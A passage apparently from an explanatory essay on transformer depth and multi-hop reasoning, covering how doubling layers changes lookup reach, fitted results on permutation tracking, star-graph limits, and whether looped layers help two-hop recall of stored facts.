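Suppose that a new model runs twice as many layers per token as the old one. A network that goes back one hop per layer then covers twice as many hops. A network that merges segments can carry out twice as many rounds, and since each round doubles its reach, twice as many rounds square it:

2^(2r) = (2^r)²

where r is the original number of rounds. By the formula for k-hop lookups, six layers reach 31 hops and twelve reach 2,047. This is even more than the square of 31, because the network needs its preparatory layers only once.

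Trained networks gain less from doubling their depth. According to the line that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their permutation experiments, a 12-layer network can track about 55 moves and a 24-layer network about 310, roughly a tenth of 55². Extended to 48 layers, the line would give about 10,000 moves, but they tested no network deeper than 24 layers.

Squaring the reach of an 80-layer model makes no practical difference on chains whose steps are easy to merge, because its reach already exceeds the length of any prompt. Extra depth matters more for problems whose steps are hard to merge, such as rules with several conditions, but doubling the depth only doubles the number of rounds the model can perform on them.

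Neither calculation predicts what a deeper model will learn to do. On star graphs, something other than depth limited the networks, so doubling their layers would probably not have doubled the number of hops.

Looping might still help with two-hop questions about stored facts in a way that adding different layers doesn't. If the second fact is stored in a layer that the computation has already passed, a looped network runs that layer again. This works only if the lower layers can use vectors produced by higher ones. Mozer and colleagues cite several studies in which repeating layers of an already trained transformer improved its reasoning without further training, which suggests that lower layers often can do this.
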